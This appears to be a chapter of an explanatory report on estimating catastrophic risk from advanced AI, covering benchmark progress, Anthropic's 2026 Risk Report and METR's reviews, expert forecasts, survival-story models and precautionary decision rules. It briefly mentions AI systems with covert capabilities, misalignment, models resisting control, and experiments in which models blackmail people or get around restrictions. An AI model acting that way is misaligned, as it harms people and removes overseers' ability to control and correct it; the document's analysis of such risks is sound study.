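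METR (2026) found a similar weakness in June, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. On a separate open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and focused too much on the wrong information. METR judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

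But research may speed up without full automation. If AI makes people much faster at the parts with checkable answers, they can spend more time choosing measures and judging results. The dispute is therefore partly about how much of AI research consists of this kind of judgement, and how fast AI will get better at it.

People often find the normal-technology view reassuring. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because readers want it to be true. That may explain its popularity but isn't evidence against it. A better reason for caution is that obstacles may hold back the benefits more than the dangers. Suppose, in the invented example, that slow institutions cut the gain from extreme ability from 100 to 30 and leave the risk at 5%. Extreme ability is then worth

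0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −21.5

instead of +45. Some obstacles do prevent harm, since an AI can't run a power grid unless a utility lets it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't have to wait for Hugging Face to adopt them. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slow adoption isn't enough protection. They want several kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

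The two camps agree on more than their forecasts suggest. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) lists what the normal-technology view shares with that of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. Both camps agree that alignment remains unsolved and that nobody should let AI control critical systems by itself. They also want independent audits and no unmonitored recursive self-improvement. A person can support these measures without deciding which camp's timeline is right.

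### How the forecasts have fared

When Cowen's essay appeared in the Free Press in 2023, a reader with decades of experience in technology replied that AI would keep producing impressive collections and syntheses of human knowledge "for a long time to come". Three years later, during the wave of results djbinder counted, AI was proving theorems that no human had proved. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI only rearranges what people already know.

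Scores on difficult tests have risen just as abruptly. FrontierMath is a collection of hard mathematics problems. When its hardest section came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can solve unfamiliar problems that people find manageable. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reported that humans could solve all of its environments and that the leading models scored under 1%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) cites ARC Prize results showing that by November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The low scores in March therefore did not reflect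 a lasting limit.

These results are strong evidence against forecasts that AI would stall at solving well-defined problems. They are weaker evidence that superintelligence will arrive on schedule, because the tests all have checkable answers. Amodei's "powerful AI" would also have to work alone on open-ended projects. So far his forecast looks right about mathematics but premature about research. The results hardly test the normal-technology view, which is mostly about how fast society changes, and Narayanan and Kapoor published it less than two years ago.

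Rapid progress also makes existing tests too easy. METR's 38 tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities because they included too few problems that it couldn't solve. Nearly completing a test shows that a model can do at least that much. The forecaster in the invented example should therefore move some credence away from the low level, but she has little basis for dividing it between the other two.

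### Low risk because of limited ability

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's own models as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

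METR reviewed that argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

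This kind of safety doesn't last as models improve. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims and a 1% chance that a model with such aims could cause a catastrophe. The risk is

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1%.

If the next model is no better aligned, but has a 50% chance of succeeding if it tries, the risk is

0.1 × 0.5 = 5%.

The risk has risen fifty-fold, although the developers' control over the model's aims hasn't got any worse. Anyone reassured by the first figure would need to know how much of the safety came from the model's good aims and how much from its limited abilities. Anthropic lists related doubts among the limitations of its own analysis, including that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

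The October review had limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much more access when it studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence it found most informative from the published version, so outsiders can't judge which interpretation they would favour.

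In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning that AI was automating AI research.

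## Estimates of catastrophe and why experts disagree

Anthropic and METR both called the risk from the models of mid-2026 "low", which could mean anything from one in a million to a few per cent. Warnings can be just as vague. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). People who argue about AI often ask one another for a number instead, called "p(doom)". Numbers are easier to compare if they refer to the same thing.

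### What the number refers to

A 5% probability of an AI catastrophe is a degree of belief rather than a measured frequency, because we can't repeat the century and count how often a catastrophe occurs. To interpret such an estimate, we need to know which event the forecaster means, by what date, and whether the forecaster is assuming that advanced AI arrives.

The choice of event alone can change experts' estimates thirty-fold. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Members of the public gave 35%. But the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts gave only a 2% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a catastrophe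 killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

The same article contrasts that 2% with Amodei's 25%, which it describes as his estimate of the chance of human extinction within a few decades. But Amodei told the news site Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which needn't mean extinction.

News reports can confuse a probability with a share of people. According to International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), respondents to a study saw a 20% chance that AI would do something catastrophic within five years, such as causing a million deaths. According to the headline, one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. If both statements come from the same answers, one of them is wrong. A group of scientists who each see a 20% chance of catastrophe is different from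 a group in which a fifth are certain of it and the rest see no danger.

Forecasts also depend on how much progress is assumed. LEAP's experts gave separate forecasts for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and for one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The table compares these with two other sets of forecasts of nearly the same event, an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within five years. One comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the tournament brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The other is the median forecast of four leading AI models, which the institute began publishing in September 2026.

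| Who made the forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| 30 AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 were lower in 2026 than in 2022, although AI had become far more capable. This doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the two groups contained different people and the earlier one was small. The AI models aren't an independent check on either group, since they are trained on text that includes people's published estimates. The models' estimates for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

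The tournament's forecasters rated extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, much less likely than a catastrophe on this scale. AI experts put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Experts across all the tournament's fields put the chance of extinction from any cause at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%, as Ezra Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

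### Four ways to survive

A forecaster can simply name a figure, but it is easier to check a figure that she has built from parts. Most such attempts list what would have to happen for AI to destroy humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive, and describe four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
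- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of doing so.

AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. The calculation starts with the probability that there is no technical plateau. It multiplies this by the probability that there is no ban, given that there is no technical plateau, then by the probability that alignment fails, given that neither plateau occurs, and finally by the probability that oversight fails, given all the earlier failures. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance gets

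0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%.

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the result for several imaginary people. Each row below gives the chance that a story comes true if the earlier ones fail.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
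| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each story, and by a factor of 6,561 on the probability of destruction. Someone who will say only that each story has a chance of between 5% and 25% is left with a range from 32% to 81%. (The paper gives the lower end as 24%, but 0.75⁴ is 0.32.)

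Cappelen and colleagues doubt each of the stories. The money and talent going into AI make a technical plateau unlikely, and AI may soon speed up its own development. A ban would need worldwide agreement, though every country would gain by breaking it. Powerful AI systems may compete with people for resources and resist control. Oversight would have to be almost perfect, because small risks add up over the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues consider. A 0.01% risk each year, for instance, becomes 26% over 3,000 years.

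They conclude that the probability of destruction is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance can keep the total below 5% only if she thinks alignment or oversight has more than a 75% chance of saving humanity from extremely powerful AI. That seems a fair challenge to anyone who dismisses the risk. But the 5% covers thousands of years and includes futures in which people survive but can no longer direct their own lives, so it doesn't conflict with a much lower figure for extinction by 2100.

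### When safeguards fail together

The multiplication is correct only if each factor really takes the earlier failures into account, and people easily forget to do this. Suppose there is an even chance that the world will handle AI carefully. In a careful world, a ban, alignment and oversight each have an 80% chance of working. In a careless one, each has a 20% chance. Averaged over the two worlds, each has a 50% chance, so a forecaster who also gives a technical plateau 50% might multiply four halves and get 6.25%. The true figure is

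0.5 × (0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.8³) = 13%,

which is twice as high. If a ban has already failed, the world is probably a careless one, and alignment and oversight will probably fail as well.

One story can also make another more likely. *Automation and Its Discontents*, by Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, points out that even a temporary ban would give researchers more time to work on alignment and oversight. A ban that eventually collapsed might therefore leave humanity safer than no ban at all. But if angry workers forced a ban because AI was taking their jobs, they might want to stop alignment research too.

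Preventing small accidents could backfire for the same reason. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that a serious accident might frighten governments into a ban, so safety work that prevents it could make a ban less likely. They recommend being ready to use accidents politically. Sterri and Skjelbred find this ethically doubtful if it means letting people come to harm. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they don't support causing accidents.

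Dung, a philosopher at Bochum, objects that the list of ways to survive may be incomplete. For example, there might be many superhuman AI systems, some of them misaligned, and the others would stop any one of them from taking over, much as other people have so far stopped any one person from destroying humanity. Forecasters who overlook ways to survive will overestimate the chance of destruction. If they instead list ways humanity could be destroyed, any omissions will make their estimate too low. Dung therefore treats the first method as giving an upper bound and the second as giving a lower bound. A forecaster whose lower bound exceeds her upper bound has made a mistake somewhere.

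Cappelen and colleagues accept rivalry between AI systems as a possible fifth survival story. If it had a 30% chance of saving humanity when the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's 6.25% risk estimate would fall to 4.4%. But they doubt that forecasters have missed much. They compare the problem to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. Once the host has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, it would be strange if the friend stayed away for an entirely different reason. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because hosts have experience of guests not turning up, but nobody has seen a species survive something more intelligent that it built.

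Another critic, Rory Svarc, defends alignment by arguing that conflicting aims needn't lead to destruction, since countries often have conflicting aims and rarely wipe one another out. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter each other because their power is roughly comparable, but humans might have no way to deter a superintelligence. They add that they claimed only that alignment was uncertain enough to leave a significant risk, not that it was nearly hopeless.

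### What AI researchers say

In autumn 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Half saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Among these optimists, 48% saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, while 59% of the pessimists saw at least a 5% chance of extremely good ones.

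Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to the survey's questions and to its links with effective altruism, a movement that has made AI one of its main concerns. Critics say that asking about extinction encourages people to treat it as a serious prospect. Wording does matter, since the share of researchers who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% depending on how the question was put. But it doesn't explain why more than a third gave at least 10% under every wording.

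Researchers gave a different picture when a survey let them name their own worries. In summer 2024, a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw about as many of each, and 9% saw more risks. When the team asked researchers what worried them most, existential threats were not among the main answers, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. These results are compatible with the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher can think that extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which she sees every day.

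The UCL survey also predates most of the progress that has since impressed or alarmed people. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by November 2026 more than half of the AI researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced models. Researchers could support slowing or stopping development while still expecting AI to bring more benefits than harm.

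### A disagreement that survived discussion

Experts don't seem to disagree only because they have read different things, since their disagreement can persist after they compare notes. In a follow-up to its tournament, with results published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would bring together the views of 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. After long discussions, the two groups remained about that far apart.

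Part of the gap was about timing. Asked about a broader category, bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The definition of existential catastrophe was also narrow. Apart from extinction, it covered only a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Someone who expects AI to take control and run a rich world for its own purposes could be very worried and still give a low probability.

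In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of such disagreements in a much larger collection of arguments. They used several language models to analyse what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. The models broke each opinion into premises, including unstated ones, and sorted them into facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. On existential risk, the models paired 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two people settled all the others.

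| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The expected share is how often each kind of premise would cause disagreement if people disputed all kinds equally often. Forecasts cause disagreement more than twice as often as expected, and premises about present facts only half as often.

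The disagreement between Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, is typical. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with defences keeping pace and good AI systems containing bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and argues that nobody gets a second chance after an existential catastrophe.

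The study covers only what podcast guests said, and guests may leave out values they think everyone shares. Koçak and colleagues respond that their method recovers unstated premises, and that it did find disputes about values when the subject was friendship with AI. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments. But a language model also decided which disagreements were at the root of others, and those decisions are harder to verify than the extraction the reviewers checked.

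If the result is right, evidence could settle much of the dispute. Progress in 2026 has already weakened one of the optimists' most common arguments, that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Evidence about whether people can recover from a serious failure is harder to get, because nobody wants to cause such a failure to find out.

### Are the estimates good enough for policy?

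Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the probability of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and astronomers can use physics to calculate the risk from an asteroid. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no past cases or tested theory to use, so they can rely only on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor thought such forecasts make guesses look more precise than they are.

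Even a good forecasting record is weak evidence that someone can accurately estimate the chance of a rare disaster. Imagine two superforecasters who have each assessed the same 100 unlikely disasters, one giving every disaster a 1% chance and the other 0.1%. The first forecaster's estimates imply a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens, and the second's imply a 90% chance. If none happens, the result favours the second forecaster by a factor of only about 2.5, although their estimates differ tenfold. Few forecasters have a record on even 100 such events.

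Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, replies, much as Alexander did to Cowen, that something we can't estimate well may still kill us. That is true, but it is also true of many other dangers, so a government can't decide what to do on that basis alone.

A better reply is that every decision relies on some estimate, even if nobody writes it down. When a government decides whether to let a company release a powerful model, it is judging whether the risk is small enough. The estimate doesn't always have to be precise. If a safety rule is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.01%, it doesn't matter whether the true figure is 0.12% or 20%. But if a rule is worthwhile only above 5%, the decision depends on whether the sceptics or the concerned group are right, and Narayanan and Kapoor's warning applies in full.

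They recommend policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. This avoids having to agree on how large the risk is, but it suits people who think the risk is low, because a policy that makes sense at a negligible risk may be far too weak at a high one.

Anyone's overall figure can also mislead, because it already includes a guess about what people will do. Some LEAP forecasters gave low answers because they expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% because she expects strict rules, and would give 6% without them. A minister who cites her 2% as a reason not to pass those rules has misunderstood it. He needs to know the difference the rules make, which is four percentage points. Cappelen and colleagues also note that a probability that assumes a particular safety strategy may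 be more useful for decisions than an overall one.

### Whom a layperson should believe

The philosopher David Christensen gives the example of two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic and equally sober, neither should stay confident in her own answer. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers. Some argue that peers who disagree should always move their views closer together, and others that the one who reasoned correctly may keep hers.

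A layperson reading about AI is in a different position, since she isn't a peer of either side and usually has no calculation of her own to defend. She has to decide how much to trust each group. If she thinks the concerned group and the sceptics are equally likely to be right, her credence should be the ordinary average of 20% and 0.12%, or about 10%. If she gives the concerned group only one chance in ten, it should be

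0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.12% = 2.1%,

which is still more than seventeen times the sceptics' figure. A low estimate can't pull an average down nearly as far as a high one can pull it up. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, the square root of the two figures multiplied together, which is about 1.5% here. It suits a case where both groups are making errors of scale about the same quantity, rather than one where one group is simply right.

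The number of experts who agree is a poor guide to how dangerous AI is, because people's views affect which field they choose. People who find AI frightening are more likely to spend their careers studying its dangers, so a group of specialists in existential risk will contain many worried people whether or not the danger is great. AI developers are more likely to have found the technology promising from the start, and colleagues who become alarmed may leave. People with strong views may also be more likely to answer surveys. Finally, ten researchers convinced by the same book provide less evidence than ten who reached their views independently.

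Money can bias estimates in both directions. Talk of extinction makes a company's product sound powerful, which may attract investors, but it also invites regulation. An executive might exaggerate the danger or play it down, depending on which matters more at the time. Safety organisations depend on donors who think the risk is serious, and some critics have built large audiences by calling it hype. Such a motive makes a person's estimate weaker evidence, as it does for Amodei's forecasts, but it doesn't make the opposite view more likely to be true.

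Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions of AI progress against 18 months of results. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. LEAP's experts think rapid progress raises the risk about five-fold over the longer periods, so this record is a reason to trust the superforecasters' low risk estimates a little less. It doesn't show that company leaders are good judges of danger, because judging danger and predicting progress are different skills.

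### Expecting to become more worried

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that many people become more worried about AI when they see an impressive new system, even if they had long expected such systems. If they expected it, seeing it shouldn't have changed their minds much. A rational person can't expect new evidence to raise her estimate of the risk on average, because if she knew that tomorrow's evidence would make her more worried, she would already have reason to be more worried today.

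Suppose that a woman's credence in an AI catastrophe is 10%, and she thinks that a coming series of tests will move it either to 40% or to 0%. Her credence today has to equal the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is. If q is the probability of moving to 40%, then

q × 40% + (1 − q) × 0% = 10%,

so q must be one quarter. If she thinks the bad result is as likely as the good one, her credence should already be 20%. If she is sure of the bad result, it should be 40%.

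She can still expect her credence to rise more often than it falls, as long as the falls are larger. If it will move from 10% to either 11% or 0%, the rise must have a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. Her worry can therefore increase slightly year after year without her being irrational, provided she also sees some chance of evidence that would greatly reassure her.

The same rule tests whether a set of forecasts fits together. Treat the LEAP medians for 2100 as one person's views, and ignore the possibility of progress between slow and rapid. She gives 5% overall, 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These figures fit together only if she gives rapid progress a probability of three eighths, since

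0.375 × 10% + 0.625 × 2% = 5%.

If she actually thinks rapid progress is 80% likely, her overall figure should be 8.4%, and she needn't wait until 2030 to raise it.

Carlsmith's rule applies only to people who expect to respond sensibly to evidence. Someone who expects a frightening film to double her credence in catastrophe shouldn't double it in advance. People who have become more worried since 2023 haven't necessarily broken the rule. Todd's scores show that progress surprised most forecasters, and a surprise is a good reason to change one's mind. Someone who predicted that progress correctly needs to justify her increased worry with something else she didn't expect, such as how the systems behaved.

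## How much weight to give the worst case

Expected value gives hopes and fears equal weight, so a 5% chance of losing something counts as much as a 5% chance of gaining something equally good. Hans Jonas thought people should not weigh them equally when judging powerful technology. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he gave priority to "the Bad over the Good Prognosis", meaning that if some forecasters expect bliss and others expect doom, people should act on the warning.

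*The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) traces this to the duty Jonas put before all others, that humanity go on existing. Only humans can take responsibility for anything, so responsibility would disappear if they died out. *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand, 2019) adds that Jonas thought the effects of modern technology reach further than anyone can predict.

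Jonas also believed that people learn what they value through fear. "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want," he wrote, so moral philosophers should consult their fears before their wishes. A citizen may discover how much she cares about governing herself only when she imagines machines doing it for her. Fear is useful for this, but it doesn't follow that a loss deserves more weight or is more likely than an equally large gain.

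The duty to keep humanity in existence is a better reason for giving the worst case more weight, since no later success could make up for extinction. But it is little help when both choices could lead to extinction. Someone who expects an engineered plague to wipe out humanity if there is no advanced AI could use Jonas's rule to demand that companies build AI faster.

*Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes Jonas's remark that a prophecy of doom "is made to avert its coming", so it would be unjust to mock the alarmists when things turn out well. This is fair to the scientists who warned about the ozone layer, but it also excuses warnings that were simply wrong, unless those who give them say what will happen if people do nothing and what evidence would change their minds.

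### Choosing the least bad worst case

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. It ignores probabilities. Someone who followed it would take a guaranteed $1 over a 99.9% chance of $1 million, because the worst outcome of the gamble is getting nothing.

The political philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only for special circumstances, and Gardiner (2004) applied them to climate change. The rule is reasonable when three conditions hold:

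- People have no probabilities for the outcomes, or have good reason to doubt the ones they have.
- They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have outcomes that they can't accept.

Gardiner argued that climate change plausibly meets all three conditions. Nobody knew the probability of abrupt changes in the climate, some of these changes would be catastrophic, and stabilising emissions would cost only about 2% of world output. He quoted the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that with a loss of this size, Americans would double their incomes in 2062 instead of 2060.

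Advanced AI mostly meets the condition about probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, the gap between 20% and 0.12% remained after long discussion, which is a good reason to doubt any single figure. But we aren't completely ignorant of the probabilities. Anthropic and METR both had enough evidence of the limited abilities of mid-2026 models to call the risk from those models low.

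The condition about gains is much harder to meet. Extra wealth has diminishing returns, but longer life matters enormously to someone who is dying. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 310 million people would die during a five-year delay, and advanced AI might have saved some of them. That loss is very large on the person-affecting view but small compared with the whole future on the impersonal view, so people who disagree about whose lives count will also disagree about whether maximin applies.

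Extinction is unacceptable, but maximin also requires a cautious option that avoids it. If war or a plague could wipe out humanity without advanced AI, the worst outcome is the same whether or not we build it, and we can't use maximin to choose. To get an answer, someone has to set war and plague aside as too unlikely to count. According to Hopster, writers on precaution agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility rather than "a far-fetched fantasy". That is sensible, but deciding what is realistic requires a rough judgement of probability, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

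Gardiner later proposed a stricter version, in which the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe and requires very little sacrifice. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that people following almost any rule would take such a precaution, so agreement about these cases doesn't show which rule to follow when protection requires large sacrifices or may fail. Most proposals to slow AI down have both problems. Gardiner's conditions fit less burdensome measures better, such as monitoring AI agents while they work, but those can also be justified by expected value.

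Minimax regret, another rule that needs no probabilities, can lead to the opposite choice. Under this rule, a person works out how far each option could leave her short of the best she could have done, and chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Suppose that building advanced AI leads to a future worth 100 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't, and that refraining guarantees 40. Maximin favours refraining, because 40 is better than 0. But refraining could leave her 60 short, if the AI would have been safe, while building could leave her only 40 short, so minimax regret favours building. If refraining guarantees 70 instead, the largest shortfall is 30 for refraining and 70 for building, and both rules favour refraining.

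### The precautionary principle

Treaties and laws more often use the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. The weak form comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments must not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

The strong form comes from a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. Its statement says that when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", people should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". A threat is therefore enough to require action, whereas Rio only removes an excuse for delay. The rest of the statement, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, puts the burden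 of proof on whoever proposes the activity and requires an open, democratic process that examines the alternatives.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Suppose a regulator must decide whether to allow an AI system that designs new drugs. Criminals might use it to design poisons, so the principle counts against allowing it. But patients might die without the drugs, so the principle also counts against a ban, and against any compromise that leaves some of either risk.

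Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they consider only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, trust nature more than new technology, and notice dangers that come easily to mind. His explanation seems to fit AI, since a single death caused by an AI system would make the news and deaths from aging rarely do.

Sunstein's objection is weaker against a precautionary principle limited to catastrophes, and he accepts one himself. In *Laws of Fear*, he finds maximin appealing for potentially catastrophic risks when science can't assign them probabilities. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, adds that politicians may delay too long when a precaution costs money now and its benefits come much later. But limiting the principle to catastrophes doesn't remove every conflict, since Bostrom expects catastrophic risks both with and without superintelligence.

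Steel replies to Sunstein that the principle is a template whose users decide how much evidence of harm they need, how serious the harm must be, and what precaution should follow. They should avoid any version that lets scientific uncertainty delay action indefinitely. The precaution must also be in proportion to the threat, and Steel sets two tests for this. The first, consistency, requires that the version used to justify a precaution not also count against it. The second, efficiency, requires people to prefer the cheaper of the precautions that pass the first test.

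Under the version "if an activity could possibly cause human extinction, ban it", a permanent ban on advanced AI fails the consistency test, because the ban could possibly cause extinction too, by leaving people without a defence against some future plague. Another version is "if there is some scientific evidence that an activity could cause extinction, require outside tests first". Experiments in which models blackmail people or get around restrictions provide some such evidence about advanced AI. The testing requirement passes the consistency test, because there is hardly any evidence that a few months of outside testing would cause extinction.

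This answers the charge that the principle always contradicts itself, and it moves the dispute to how much evidence is enough. A critic can still object to a particular precaution. If she believes compulsory tests would drive developers into secret military programmes, she can argue that the tests are dangerous too, but she would need evidence about as good as the evidence for misalignment.

*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule could capture all sensible caution, and points to the variety of precautions in navigation. A captain may slow down in fog, post a lookout and keep well away from rocks without following any one formula. This works for captains, whose long experience of fog and rocks can take the place of a rule, but governments have little experience of advanced AI.

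### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory that is more cautious than expected value but, unlike maximin, still uses probabilities. Briggs (2015) explains it in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book of the same name. The theory starts with the utility of the worst outcome. For each better outcome, it adds the gain in utility over the outcome just below it, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The function r describes a person's attitude to risk and rises from 0 to 1 as p does. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility.

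Suppose that success with advanced AI is worth 100, catastrophe is worth 0, and a safe baseline is worth 70. A cautious person has r(p) = p². If the chance of success is 90%, going ahead scores

0 + 0.9² × (100 − 0) = 81,

which beats 70, so she accepts. If the chance is 80%, going ahead scores 0.8² × 100 = 64, and she refuses, although the expected value is 80. The lowest chance of success she would accept is the square root of 0.7, or about 84%. Her acceptable-risk threshold is therefore about 16%, compared with 30% for someone who maximises expected value.

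The utilities already account for diminishing returns, the source of caution in Jones's models, so her caution comes from something else. Buchak argues that an expected utility calculation values each possible outcome separately, while a reasonable person may also care about the gamble as a whole, including how far apart its best and worst outcomes are.

The rule makes Jonas's preference for bad forecasts precise. With r(p) = p², a 1% risk of catastrophe counts as 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, while a 1% chance of a wonderful outcome counts as 0.01², or 0.01%. With r(p) = p¹⁰, the same 1% risk counts as almost 10%. As the power increases, the results approach those of maximin, which counts only what is certain.

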